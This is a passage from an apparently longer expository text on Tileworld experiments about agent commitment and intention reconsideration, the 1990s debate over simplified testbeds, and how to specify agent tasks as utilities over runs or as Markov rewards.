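Reacting to new holes can also make the agent stop to replan for too small an improvement. Say the agent is 5 steps from its target when an equally valuable hole appears 3 steps away. With a planning time of 4, it would need 7 ticks to plan a new route and walk to the new hole, but 5 to reach the old one. If the sole aim is to reach the next hole sooner, switching helps only when the new hole is more than 4 steps nearer. With a planning time of 0.5, one step nearer is enough. A good rule for reacting to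 new holes should therefore account for planning time.

### What the result depends on

The target-watching agent can always see whether its target still exists, without spending any time looking. It needs this ability to move as fast as a bold agent and still react promptly when the target disappears. Suppose that looking at the target took half a tick and the agent looked once per step. Ten looks would add 5 ticks to the trip, as much as a blind agent wastes on average when its hole vanishes. Watching would then save time overall only if most holes vanished before the agent arrived. An agent that can see only part of the grid may be unable to watch a distant target at all, and later experimenters tested agents with limited perception.

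The cautious agent performs poorly partly because it has to make a complete new plan just to check whether its target is still the best one. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge give their own Tileworld agent a control loop that separates these steps and calls the planner only if the existing plan no longer suits the agent's intentions. Suppose choosing a target takes 0.5 ticks and planning a route takes 4. An agent that checks its choice before each of ten steps, but plans its route only once, arrives after 19 ticks, compared with 50 for the cautious agent in the earlier example and 14.5 for a bold agent under these new rules. Much of the penalty for caution in the 1991 game may therefore come from unnecessary route planning.

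Because every plan is correct and complete, the agent never discovers on the way that it has misjudged the route. If its plans could contain mistakes, it would have another reason to stop and check them, and a bold agent would sometimes follow a faulty plan to the end. Because planning time is fixed, the agent also cannot make a quick, rough plan for a hole that is about to vanish, or search longer when it has time to spare.

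Even the boldest agent commits to only one trip at a time. It chooses again once it reaches the hole, so its information is never older than the time it takes to plan the trip and walk there. An agent that planned a tour of five holes and didn't reconsider until it reached the last would be committed for much longer, and more of its targets could vanish in the meantime. The success of bold agents on this grid therefore doesn't show that an agent should commit as firmly to long plans.

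Kinny and Georgeff also fixed each agent's strategy in advance. Schut and Wooldridge object that this is impractical in an open environment, because the designer can't know beforehand how the environment will behave. An agent set to be bold because its world changes slowly will stay bold if the world speeds up, even if the losses from its abandoned trips begin to outweigh the time it saves on planning.

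## Can results from an artificial grid be trusted? The 1993 debate and the 1994 replication

Kinny and Georgeff's agents saw the whole grid without effort, and every route they planned was correct. A robot delivering messages in a real office has neither advantage. If commitment helps only under such conditions, the 1991 results apply only to the game and won't help anyone design a robot. Steve Hanks, Martha Pollack and Paul Cohen debated how much researchers can learn from simplified worlds in *Benchmarks, Test Beds, Controlled Experimentation, and the Design of Agent Architectures* (1993). All three had worked on such worlds: Hanks on Truckworld, Pollack on the Tileworld and Cohen on Phoenix. In 1994 Pollack reported a new test of commitment in a larger Tileworld, with more trials per condition than either earlier study.

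### Other simulated worlds

Several testbeds were available by the early 1990s. They differed in what an experimenter could control and in how much of the real world they left out.

| Testbed | What happens in it | What the experimenter can vary | What it simplifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA TileWorld | An agent grips and moves tiles on a grid while winds blow | Speed of movement, the winds, how often actions go wrong | Space is a grid, and the tasks are puzzles with tiles |
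| MICE | Several agents move about a grid and must coordinate | The agents and the ways they can affect one another | Almost all physical detail |
| Phoenix | Bulldozers fight forest fires | Where and when fires start, the wind, the number of bulldozers, their speed, fuel and field of view | One simulated boss and a few bulldozers replace hundreds of firefighters |
| Truckworld | A truck carries cargo along a network of roads | Events on the roads, the reliability of sensors and actions | The truck receives symbols instead of images |

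Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed their TileWorld independently of Pollack's. In it, the agent can veer off course or lose its grip on a tile, so it may need to replan because its own last action failed. Kinny and Georgeff's agents never had to replan for that reason. In her workshop slides, included in the notes edited by Drummond and colleagues, Pollack says the NASA version has much richer goals than her own grid, but that its settings and measures of success are harder to specify.

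Phoenix had the most detailed landscape. David Hart and Paul Cohen wrote in the same notes that its map of Yellowstone came from Defense Mapping Agency data. Simulated fires burn faster in brush than in mature forest, spread uphill and sometimes jump the strips that bulldozers clear to stop them. Each bulldozer knows only what it has seen or been told by others. In one standard scenario, the wind strengthens and shifts, and a fire that had threatened only forest now threatens houses. The simulated boss must then decide whether the current plan is still worth finishing, which is intention reconsideration in a more lifelike setting.

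Hart and Cohen measured the results in several ways, including forest burned, houses burned, bulldozers lost, fuel used and time to contain the fire. If one agent saves two more houses than another but loses a bulldozer, the experimenter can't say which did better without deciding how many houses a bulldozer is worth. Pollack's slides call the Phoenix metrics "not well-defined". The Tileworld avoids this problem by assigning points to every achievement, but real tasks may not have such scores.

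### What control makes possible

Pollack said that she and her colleagues had kept the Tileworld simple, giving up realism "in the short run, at least", to avoid the confounding effects of a real environment.

A busy morning in the delivery office confounds several factors, because more requests arrive, more people block the corridors and more customers change their minds, all at the same time. If the robot does badly, its owner can't tell whether it reconsidered too often, chose bad routes or had too much work. On a grid, the experimenter can double the rate of requests without changing how often people block the corridors.

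Some critics thought that AI programs were too complicated for this method. In *Ecological Validity*, part of a 1995 textbook on experiments in AI, Cohen presents the dispute as a conversation between two friends, Fred and Abigail. Fred worries about the huge number of factors to control. Abigail argues, and Cohen agrees, that most of them can be left to chance. If she tests two agents on enough randomly generated grids, lucky and unlucky layouts will roughly balance out for both, so she doesn't need to fix the position of every obstacle.

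Fred's better objection is that an experimenter who varies only one factor will learn only about that factor, in that program. The result will be small and may not apply to other systems. Pat Langley had suggested an answer at the 1990 workshop. He argued that in a young experimental science, it may be enough to find that one method beats another under certain conditions. Later experiments should yield quantitative relations that predict performance in situations not yet observed, and eventually a theory that explains those relations.

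The finding that boldness helps when planning is slow belongs to Langley's early stage. It gives a designer a reason to try boldness if her robot plans slowly, but she can't use it to work out how long planning must take before her robot should be bold.

### Hanks's objection

Hanks did not think the Tileworld agents were significant progress in themselves. Cohen's *Ecological Validity* quotes a passage of the joint article in which Hanks examines two experiments and lists what made the planning feasible. The agent had free and perfect information and at most four basic actions, and it didn't have to reason about their indirect effects. Its goals were all of the same form and did not interact strongly.

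According to Hanks, the experimenters therefore also had to show that a researcher can study certain aspects of the world in isolation, and that the principles she finds will still apply after she removes the simplifications. Without that argument, a grid agent's score has no bearing on the design of a more interesting agent.

The argument could fail if, for example, the agent's information were imperfect. The best agent of 1991 was bold but replanned as soon as its target vanished. If it is 10 steps from its target, looks once per step and needs 4 ticks to make a plan, it arrives after 14 ticks. But if one look in five wrongly reported that the hole was gone, the agent would make two unnecessary plans on an average trip and arrive after 22 ticks, no faster than an agent that replans every four steps. In a world where holes seldom vanish, an agent that ignored the sensor would do better.

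An experimenter can answer such a case by adding the missing difficulty and repeating the test. Pollack's 1990 slides already listed the reliability of perception as a planned extension, and the NASA TileWorld allowed for unreliable actions. But simplifications can interact. Removing ten of them one at a time takes ten new experiments, while testing every combination takes 1,024. Nobody will run them all, so the experimenter needs some reason to think that most of the combinations don't matter.

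Cohen looked for that reason in the purpose of the experiment. He agreed that the danger was real, and compared Hanks's complaint with one from the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who objected to experiments that flash an image at a person for a tiny fraction of a second because nothing in ordinary life resembles such an image. Cohen thought researchers could avoid irrelevant results if they had a question in mind that went beyond the experiment.

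Cohen (1995), in *The Purposes of Experiments*, contrasts two controlled comparisons. One researcher compares two learning algorithms only to see which is faster. Another compares identical twins reared together with identical twins reared apart to estimate how much of people's performance is due to their genes. Only the twin study bears on a question that matters outside the experiment. Cohen calls comparisons like the first "face value" experiments and thinks their results generalise only by luck.

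The Tileworld experiments do better than that, because they were meant to test whether a slow reasoner gains more than it loses by keeping to its intentions. That question also arises for the household robot and the firefighting boss, but the answer found in Tileworld may not hold for them. Hanks could accept that the question was general and still doubt that an agent with four actions was the right one to test it on. Following Cohen's advice makes an experiment more likely to be useful, but it doesn't provide the argument Hanks wanted.

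Cohen instead proposed combining two methodologies. In *AAAI-90 Survey*, Cohen (1991) reviewed 150 papers from a major AI conference and found that the two had complementary strengths, but that neither sufficed for both designing and analysing AI systems. He and Adele Howe had also told the 1990 workshop that AI researchers usually show that a mechanism is sufficient for a behaviour but rarely show that the alternatives would fail. By that standard, an experiment on filtering should compare it with other ways of reducing deliberation.

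### What a grid leaves out

Some of the workshop's participants had more radical doubts. The organisers had not expected a consensus and did not get one.

Rodney Brooks wanted to test mobile robots. In his slides, he complained that simulations give an agent too little sensory input, that agents built in them are hard to move to richer settings, and that simulations usually lead researchers to work on the wrong problems. He proposed simple physical tasks, such as getting from one place to another, building a map or retrieving an object, along with a standard robot that every laboratory could afford.

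His own slides also show why this would be difficult. An experimenter can't feed a robot a standard sequence of inputs, because what it senses depends on what it does. Its performance may depend critically on its sensors and motors, and slight noise may greatly change its behaviour. Two laboratories that got different results would have trouble finding out why. A shared robot would remove some of the differences, but it wouldn't let an experimenter repeat a run under identical conditions with a more cautious agent.

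Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, proposed using operating systems and databases as testbeds, which are real environments that don't require robot hardware. The article appeared in the same issue of AI Magazine as the joint one and replies to later papers by Brooks. Etzioni's first considerations included the cost, effort and expertise needed to run experiments. Software agents in a working computer system deal with files and users that weren't created for the experiment. This makes the environment real in a way that the Tileworld isn't, but the experimenter can't precisely control how often things change, such as how often users delete files.

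David Chapman warned that a simplified world may be unrealistically hard in how it treats perception and learning, as well as random events. People see at a glance which objects matter and learn a job by starting with the easy cases. If a testbed leaves out perception, the agent may have to solve by search a problem that a real agent would solve by looking.

The Tileworld's holes appear at random, so its agent has no pattern of events to exploit, but an office robot might. Suppose the robot loses 3 points whenever it stops to consider a new request and gains 20 when it switches to a better one. Half the requests arrive in a busy hour, when 30 per cent are worth switching to. The other half arrive during the rest of the day, when only 5 per cent are.

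| Policy | Average gain per request, busy hour | Average gain per request, quiet hours | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always consider | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Never consider | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Consider only in the busy hour | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

The robot that knows the daily pattern gains three times as much from reconsidering as one that always considers new requests. If the same requests arrived in random order, the robot could not use the hour to tell them apart, and it would do best to consider them all. An experimenter who generates requests at random will therefore conclude that a fixed degree of commitment is good enough, partly because she has left out the pattern that would make varying the commitment worthwhile.

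A designer can put such a pattern into a simulator once she knows about it, but Chapman argued that designers usually don't know in advance which patterns matter. He recommended a suite of benchmarks with varying difficulties and helpful features, and agents whose performance degrades gracefully as the helpful features disappear.

### How designers can build in the answer

Designers also influence the result by choosing which features to make adjustable. If Pollack and Ringuette had overlooked an important feature, adjusting the others would not reveal its effect. The 1991 grid had a setting for the length of planning but none for the resources used in looking at the target, so Kinny and Georgeff could measure the benefit of watching it but not the point at which watching stops being worthwhile.

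After the filter failed to help in 1990, Pollack's group enlarged the Tileworld to give the agent more to deliberate about. A sceptic could also object that the group kept changing the world until its theory worked.

A fairer reading is that the redesign tested the explanation for the earlier failure. If the filter had failed because deliberation was too easy, it should help when deliberation was harder, and the redesign could have shown that it didn't. But the redesign could not show how often real environments resemble the enlarged game more than the original one, which a designer needs to know before adding a filter to a robot.

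The choice of tasks can also favour a system. At the workshop, Paul Rosenbloom doubted that anyone could build a set of benchmarks without a bias towards some capabilities, and asked researchers to discuss the bias openly beforehand. He also wanted to know how much of a system's success came from its architecture and how much from its user's effort.

Jaime Carbonell, Tom Mitchell and Allen Newell proposed a measure that would count that effort. A developer would receive a new task without warning and could modify the system at will, but all the time until the system did the task by itself would count. The score would be the range of tasks the system completed in an acceptable time. A developer could no longer spend six months tuning an agent to a grid and report only how fast it ran. The measure suits a buyer who needs a versatile system better than a scientist who wants to know what a filter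 does, because the score depends on the developer's skill as well as the design.

### The enlarged Tileworld

Pollack's 1994 experiment used a version of the game with several kinds of goal. The agent fills holes and also builds stockpiles of tiles with particular shapes at strategic places on the grid. It burns fuel and can refill at a "gas station". Keeping up the fuel level is a maintenance goal, which, unlike filling a hole, the agent never finishes.

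Tiles and holes now have shapes. Any tile will fill a hole, but a matching tile earns more points. The agent carries tiles instead of pushing them and can carry several at once, though a bigger load burns fuel faster.

These rules let the agent choose between plans as well as between goals. Suppose it stands at a hole that needs one tile. A tile of the wrong shape, 3 steps away, would earn 40 points, and a matching tile, 8 steps away, would earn 60. Fetching the nearer tile takes 6 steps there and back and earns 6.7 points per step, while fetching the matching tile takes 16 steps and earns 3.75 points per step. The agent should use the wrong tile if it has other work waiting and the matching one if it doesn't. It could also pick up a second tile on the way for another hole, but it would then have to refuel sooner.

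In the 1990 game, an agent that could see five holes had only five fractions to calculate. In the larger game, if each hole can be filled in six ways and the agent can refuel before or after, it has 60 plans to compare. The filter therefore had a better chance of helping in the larger game, because ignoring a new hole can save much more deliberation. It still might not help, because careful deliberation can also find better plans.

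### The 1994 experiment

Pollack tested every combination of 14 levels of commitment (the strength of the filter) and 11 levels of dynamism (the average rate at which the world changed). The most committed agent seldom reconsidered its options before completing its current plan. The least committed agent always interrupted what it was doing to weigh the significance of any change it perceived.

Each of the 154 combinations had 51 trials of 80,000 ticks, for a total of 7,854 trials. Each trial was 16 times as long as in 1990. Pollack's group had run preliminary tests to find how long a trial had to be for the agent's effectiveness to settle, and how many trials the average needed to do the same. Averaging over 51 trials reduces random variation to about 14 per cent of its single-trial level.

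More committed agents tended to be more effective. When all 14 levels were plotted on one graph, some of the curves crossed, but the trend remained clear. Pollack compared the most and least committed agents at each speed using a t statistic, which divides the difference between their average scores by the uncertainty in that difference. With this many trials, a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

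| Dynamism | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

The most committed agent had the higher average at every speed, and the difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest settings. Making eleven comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, but eight of the nine significant results remain significant under a threshold eleven times stricter. The exception is the result at dynamism 50.

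A large t can accompany a small benefit. Pollack described the difference as "not enormous", and on her graph it stays below about 0.11 on a scale where 1 means earning every available point. If the trials for the two agents were independent and varied equally, a t of 7.0 means the averages differed by about 1.4 times the typical variation between trials. The more committed agent would then reliably score higher over many games, though the less committed agent would still win some of them.

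The results at the two ends were inconclusive for different reasons. In the slowest world, scores varied widely because the agent could sometimes complete every task it received, so the test could have missed a modest benefit of commitment. In the fastest world, scores varied very little because both agents failed at nearly everything, so a low t there means the difference between them was tiny.

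Pollack also found that, beyond a certain point, making the agent more committed did not improve its performance, and making it less committed did not worsen it. If the levels worked like the thresholds of 1990, part of the explanation is that raising a threshold changes nothing once no new option can reach it, and lowering one changes nothing once every option passes it. A designer would then need to choose roughly the right range of commitment but could ignore small differences within it.

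### Why the benefit rises and falls

Pollack explained the curve by two effects that grow with the speed of the world. In a slow world, the agent meets few new options, so the filter saves little reasoning, and the agent usually has time to consider them anyway. As the world speeds up, more options appear and each delay does more harm. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its tasks, which makes each success more important and a missed opportunity a greater loss.

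In the terms of the earlier calculation for the 1990 game, ignoring an option saves c points and gives up an average of p × g, so the total benefit is the number of options times the difference. With invented figures for three worlds, it could change as follows:

| World | New options | Saved per option (c) | Given up per option (p × g) | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 points |
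| Moderate | 40 | 3 | 1 | 80 points |
| Fast | 100 | 4 | 3.8 | 20 points |

The savings and the missed opportunities both rise throughout, but in the fast world the missed opportunities have grown almost as large as the savings. If they became larger, the filter would start to do harm.

The measured difference may also have fallen because effectiveness is a normalised score and faster worlds have more points available. If Pollack divided by the points available, as Kinny and Georgeff did, an 80-point lead for the committed agent would count as 0.02 when 4,000 points were available but only 0.008 when 10,000 were.

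However, dividing every score by the same number leaves t unchanged, so normalisation alone can't explain why t fell from 7.0 to 0.7. The advantage must also have shrunk relative to the variation between trials. Missed opportunities could have caused this, but the two agents may also have lost the chance to behave differently, because commitment hardly matters when most tasks expire before either agent can finish them.

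The two explanations predict different results in still faster worlds. If losses from missed opportunities keep growing faster than the savings, the committed agent should eventually fall behind. If the agents simply have fewer chances to differ, their scores should converge and stay together. Pollack found no speed at which commitment hurt, and both agents did very badly at the fastest setting, which fits convergence at least as well as missed opportunities. The evidence supports her explanation of the rise better than her explanation of the fall.

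### Three experiments compared

The three Tileworld studies disagree about when commitment helps.

| | 1990 | 1991 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Push tiles into holes | Walk to holes | Carry shaped tiles, build stockpiles, keep up fuel |
| Form of commitment | Threshold on the score of new holes | Number of steps between plans | Strength of the filter on new options |
| Reasoning | Quick, and in parallel with movement | A set planning time, during which the agent stands still | More to deliberate about, and the least committed agent interrupts its actions |
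| Slow worlds | Filter lowers the score | Bold agent ahead when planning is slow | No reliable difference |
| Faster worlds | No net benefit | Cautious agent overtakes a blind bold one, but not one that watches its target | Committed agent ahead, until both do very badly |

The time reasoning takes is the best explanation for why commitment failed in 1990 and helped later. Kinny and Georgeff varied planning time within a single game and found that boldness helped less as planning became quicker. This suggests that an agent that can deliberate almost instantly while it walks should gain little or nothing from a filter, as was the case for Pollack and Ringuette's agent. The 1994 results support the same explanation but are weaker evidence, because Pollack changed the goals, the plans and the movement of tiles along with the amount of deliberation, and did not vary reasoning time separately.

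Differences between the filters probably explain the disagreement about fast worlds. In the 1991 study, a blind bold agent kept walking to a hole after it had vanished, which happened more often in faster worlds. Pollack's filter screened out new options that conflicted with the current plan, but it did not require an agent to pursue a goal that no longer existed. If Pollack's most committed agent dropped vanished goals, it resembled the target-watching agent of 1991, which also beat its more cautious rivals at every speed Kinny and Georgeff tested. Both studies would then suggest that an agent should ignore most new opportunities but notice when its present goal has disappeared.

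Differences between the simulated worlds may explain some of the remaining difference in results. A filter that lets through only high-scoring holes works badly when distance matters as much as score, as it did in 1990. In 1994 a hole's value also depended on the tiles available and the fuel left, so a rough filter could have made even worse mistakes, but a full comparison took more work. A dynamism of 20 in one game has no fixed equivalent in another, so one can compare the shapes of the curves but not the speeds at which they turn.

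### How far the replication answers the critics

The 1994 experiment deals with part of Hanks's list. The agent's goals now took different forms and interacted, since a trip to build a stockpile used fuel that the agent might need to fill a hole. Commitment still helped, which is evidence against the suspicion that Kinny and Georgeff's result depended on walking to one kind of target on a bare grid. It also helps that two groups, working with different versions of the game and different definitions of commitment, found a benefit.

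None of Pollack's extensions made the agent's information less complete or its actions less reliable, so the experiment does not address the objections on those points. It also does not address Brooks's complaint about sensation or Chapman's about the patterns that real agents exploit. Hanks could reasonably say that Pollack had relaxed the simplifications that were easiest to relax within a grid.

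Cohen and Howe's demand for comparisons with alternatives also remains unmet. Pollack compared stronger and weaker versions of the same filter, but did not compare the filter with an agent that estimated the value of further thought or one that used a faster method of deliberation. The results show that the benefits of filtering can outweigh its drawbacks, but not that an agent needs a filter to get those benefits.

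Pollack cautiously concluded that filtering was a feasible strategy "at least within the Tileworld" and worth investigating in more complex systems. She expected the same two effects to compete in other domains, and planned to use the point where the benefit peaked to gauge how much reasoning hurts performance there compared with missed opportunities. Phoenix would be a demanding test. An experimenter could make the wind shift increasingly often and measure whether a fire boss with only partial reports still gained by finishing its plans, and whether that gain rose and fell as it had on the grid.

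## Stating the task as a utility over whole runs

Pollack and her colleagues used the Tileworld to compare agents, while Michael Wooldridge used it in his textbook *An Introduction to MultiAgent Systems* (first published in 2002) to show how a designer can tell an agent what to do without telling it how. A designer who writes out every move has done the agent's reasoning for it, and the moves will be wrong as soon as a hole vanishes. She can instead assign a number to each possible run and leave the agent to get the highest number it can. She has to choose the numbers carefully, because two sensible ways of scoring the same runs can rank two agents in opposite orders.

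### Environments, agents and runs

Payne (2013), in *Intelligent Agents*, sets out the book's definitions. An environment has a set of possible states, one of which is the starting state. In the Tileworld, a state is the layout of the whole grid at one moment. A run is a sequence of states and actions, from the starting state to the end of the game:

```
state 0 → action 0 → state 1 → action 1 → state 2 → ... → final state
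```

The environment also has a rule that determines which states can come next, given everything that has happened so far. Several may be possible, since holes appear at random. When none is possible, the run is over.

An agent is a function that takes the run so far and returns the next action. Because its choice can depend on the past, it may act differently in the same state on two occasions. A bold agent's choice depends on the past whenever it is partway through a plan, so two bold agents on the same cell of the same grid may walk in opposite directions because they chose their targets at different times. A thermostat is purely reactive, since it responds only to the present temperature.

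A utility over runs is a function u that gives each whole run a number. Chance affects which run occurs, so the designer judges an agent by its expected utility, the average over all possible runs weighted by their probabilities:

```
expected utility = sum, over all runs r, of u(r) × P(r | agent, environment)
```

The optimal agent is the one with the highest expected utility. In one of Payne's exercises, the first agent gets 8 with probability 0.4 and 11 with probability 0.6, for an expected utility of 9.8. The second gets 70 with probability 0.1, 9 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.7, for an expected utility of 15.8. The second agent is optimal, but if each plays once and their results are independent, the first scores higher 54 per cent of the time. A designer who cares about winning most games, or about avoiding low scores, would need a different utility.

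### Scoring states or scoring runs

A designer could instead give each state a number. Payne illustrates this with a grid four cells wide and three high. The goal cell is worth 1, a trap is worth −1, and every other cell is worth −0.04, which encourages the agent to finish quickly. If moves always work, the best route is up twice and then right three times, which earns 1 − 4 × 0.04 = 0.84. If each move works only 80 per cent of the time and otherwise sends the agent sideways, the same five moves reach the goal only about 33 per cent of the time. The numbers still describe the task correctly, but the fixed list of moves is now a poor way to carry it out.

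Numbers on states have to be combined into a verdict on the run, and the designer could use their sum, their average, the highest or the lowest. Payne's complaint is that it is hard to take a long-term view when valuing states one at a time. A utility over runs avoids this step. For the Tileworld, the textbook uses:

```
                holes filled during r
u(r) = --------------------------------------
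            holes that appeared during r
```

An agent gets 1 if it fills every hole and 0 if it fills none. If no hole appears, the fraction is undefined and the designer needs a separate rule. This is a simpler version of the 1991 effectiveness measure, which weighted each hole by its score. An agent that keeps pushing a tile towards a vanished hole will tend to score less than one that turns to another hole, even though the formula has no term for routes or reconsideration.

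Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl (2014), in *Abstract Architectures for Agents*, report a common objection to such specifications, which is that it is unclear where the numbers come from. People don't usually think in utilities and find it hard to describe tasks with them. This is less of a problem in the Tileworld, because holes are easy to count.

### Averaging runs or pooling holes

Even counting leaves a choice about how to score the runs. Suppose two agents each play a quiet run, in which one hole appears, and a busy run, in which nine appear.

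| | Quiet run | Busy run | Average of the two ratios | All holes pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 of 1 | 1 of 9 | 0.56 | 2 of 10 = 0.2 |
| Agent B | 0 of 1 | 6 of 9 | 0.33 | 6 of 10 = 0.6 |

If the two runs are equally likely, the averages are the agents' expected utilities, and A is better. Pooling the holes makes B much better. Averaging gives each run the same weight, so the single hole in the quiet run counts as much as all nine in the busy one. In the delivery office, averaging would suit an owner who has a different client each day and wants to serve each one well, while pooling would suit an owner who cares equally about every request.

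*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. It treats applying a function to the result of each run and then averaging as a different formalism from averaging the totals first and then applying the function. The order matters when the function divides one total by another, but not when it only adds them.

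A designer who prefers pooling doesn't need a ratio to rank agents in a single world. The agent's actions don't affect how many holes appear, so all agents face the same number on average, and the agent with the highest pooled score is the one that fills the most holes on average. The ratio is useful mainly for comparing different worlds, as in 1991.

Outside the game, an agent may be able to influence the denominator. An office robot that stopped accepting requests after its first delivery would have a perfect ratio, one request served out of one, but a score based on the number of deliveries would be only one.

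The choice between averaging and pooling matters less in long trials. If the same number of holes appears in every run, the two methods give identical results. In trials as long as Pollack's in 1994, the number of holes probably varied by only a small proportion from run to run.

### Why the ratio is not a sum of rewards

The number of holes filled is a sum of rewards, with one point for each hole the agent fills. The ratio of holes filled to holes that appeared cannot be written as such a sum, whatever rewards the designer chooses. Suppose the agent fills 1 of 1 holes in one run and 8 of 9 in another, so the first run has the higher ratio. If each run had begun with an extra hole that vanished before the agent could reach it, the ratios would be 1/2 and 8/10, and the second run would have the higher one. A sum of rewards could not reverse the order this way, because the extra hole would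 change both totals by the same amount.

| Run | Without the missed hole | With the missed hole at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Short run | 1 of 1 = 1.00 | 1 of 2 = 0.50 |
| Long run | 8 of 9 = 0.89 | 8 of 10 = 0.80 |

The short run is better than the other run, but it becomes worse when both start with the missed hole. A sum of rewards can't produce this reversal, because the same opening adds the same amount to both totals.

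The ratio can be written as a sum of step rewards if each state also includes the number of holes filled so far and the number that have appeared so far. The reward for each step is then the change in the ratio. Suppose a hole appears, the agent fills it, and a second hole appears and vanishes. If the ratio starts at 0, the four rewards are 0, 1, −0.5 and 0. They add up to 0.5, the utility of filling one hole of two.

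Bowling, Martin and colleagues give the general form of this trick in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). For any utility over runs, the reward for a step can be the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it. Calculating this reward generally requires remembering the whole run so far, but the Tileworld needs only the two counts, which stay within fixed limits if the run has a maximum length.

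If the count has no maximum, no finite memory can hold every possible value. This rules out reward machines, a popular device that assigns rewards using a finite number of memory states. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), they can express only the objectives that regular expressions can, and a regular expression can't describe a pattern that requires unlimited counting. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) includes such a task, in which the agent must produce some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. In that paper, the reward is a function of the whole run and usually can't be split into rewards for single steps.

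### The best agent a machine can run

Even the optimal agent's expected utility may be far below 1. If two holes appear 8 steps away in opposite directions and both last 10 ticks, no agent can fill both, so the best possible score is 0.5. An agent that knows how often holes appear still doesn't know where the next one will be, so it will sometimes be too far away to reach it in time.

The optimal agent may also be impossible to build, because the definition allows any function from runs to actions, including functions too large for any computer's memory. The textbook therefore defines a bounded optimal agent, which has the highest expected utility among the agents that a particular machine can run.

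If the world keeps changing while the machine calculates, the machine's speed matters as well as its memory. Suppose the agent is in a corridor. A hole 3 steps to its left lasts 13 ticks, and a hole 4 steps to its right lasts 6. A quick program goes to the nearest hole at once. It arrives at tick 3 and could reach the other hole only at tick 10, after that hole has gone, so it scores 0.5. A careful program works out that it should go right first.

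| Program | Calculation takes 1 tick | Calculation takes 12 ticks |
|---|---|---|
| Quick (no calculation) | Fills the left hole: 0.5 | Fills the left hole: 0.5 |
| Careful | Fills the right hole at tick 5 and the left at tick 12: 1 | Both holes vanish first: 0 |

If these were the only two programs available, the careful one would be bounded optimal on the fast machine and the quick one on the slow machine. The designer doesn't have to decide separately how much thinking is reasonable, because each program's thinking time already affects its score. Bratman similarly judged habits of reconsideration by their consequences. But the definition doesn't tell the designer how to find the best program, and she would need to know how often each situation arises.

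### What rewards on states can express

Researchers in planning and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, usually state tasks as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of:

- a set of states, including a starting state, and a set of actions
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and action
- a reward for each state, or for each action taken in a state
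- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards

A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 8.1. A policy chooses an action for each state, and its value is the expected sum of the discounted rewards. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

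Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that all goals can be described well as maximising an expected sum of rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this "reward hypothesis" for rewards that depend only on the latest step. They considered three ways of stating a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, and as a ranking of runs of a fixed length. For each, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no suitable reward of this kind. One example is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

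A simpler case shows why. A robot passes two junctions on every trip, and its owner wants it to turn the same way at both. Suppose she assigns points to each turn so that left-left and right-right earn 10 points each. Those two trips contain each of the four possible turns once, and so do left-right and right-left. The two unwanted trips therefore earn 20 points between them, so at least one must earn 10 or more. No choice of points for the turns makes both wanted trips score higher than both unwanted ones.

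A utility over runs can easily express this task by assigning 1 to trips with matching turns and 0 to the rest. Rewards on states can also express it if the state at the second junction includes the robot's first turn. The same problem arises when an owner wants her robot to finish whichever delivery it starts. A reward for keeping to an intention depends on what the intention is, so the state must include that intention.

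Abel and colleagues' other kind of counterexample involves states the agent never reaches. If two policies differ only in such a state, neither a reward nor a utility over runs can make one better than the other, because both policies produce the same runs. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a designer's preferences between policies depend only on the histories they produce. The assumption seems reasonable for a test score, though a designer might still care what her robot would do in an emergency that never occurs during testing.

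Bowling and colleagues also proved that a reward on single steps can represent a designer's preferences between histories exactly when five conditions hold. Four are the standard conditions for expected utility, set out by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The designer can compare any two prospects, and her preferences are transitive. Mixing two prospects with the same third one doesn't change which she prefers, and for any prospect ranked between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good. The fifth condition, which is new, is that putting the same experience before two different histories may shrink the difference between their values by a fixed factor but can't change it in any other way. The Tileworld ratio fails this condition, since one missed hole at the start reversed the order of two runs.

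*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that Abel and colleagues gave only counterexamples, and establishes when rewards can express three classes of task, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks.

Abel and colleagues provide polynomial-time algorithms that take a task in a finite environment and either return a suitable reward or report that none exists. They applied one to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Tasks that no reward can express therefore also occur outside contrived examples, although random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks people want done.

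They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This matters for a testbed because the experimenter changes the environment on purpose. A reward that expresses the task correctly in a slow world may favour the wrong behaviour in a fast one, and the experimenter could mistake the resulting change in behaviour for an effect of speed on the agent's reasoning.

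Rewards on states remain popular because they make good policies easier to compute. Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that such rewards allow dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. A utility over whole runs generally doesn't allow this. Subramani and colleagues found no formalism that is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. This difficulty affects designers who want an agent to calculate or learn its best policy, but not experimenters who only want to score finished games.

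### Passing or failing

Many tasks have no natural scale, and the designer only wants to know whether the agent did what she asked. She can give each run a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. The agent's expected utility is then its probability of success.

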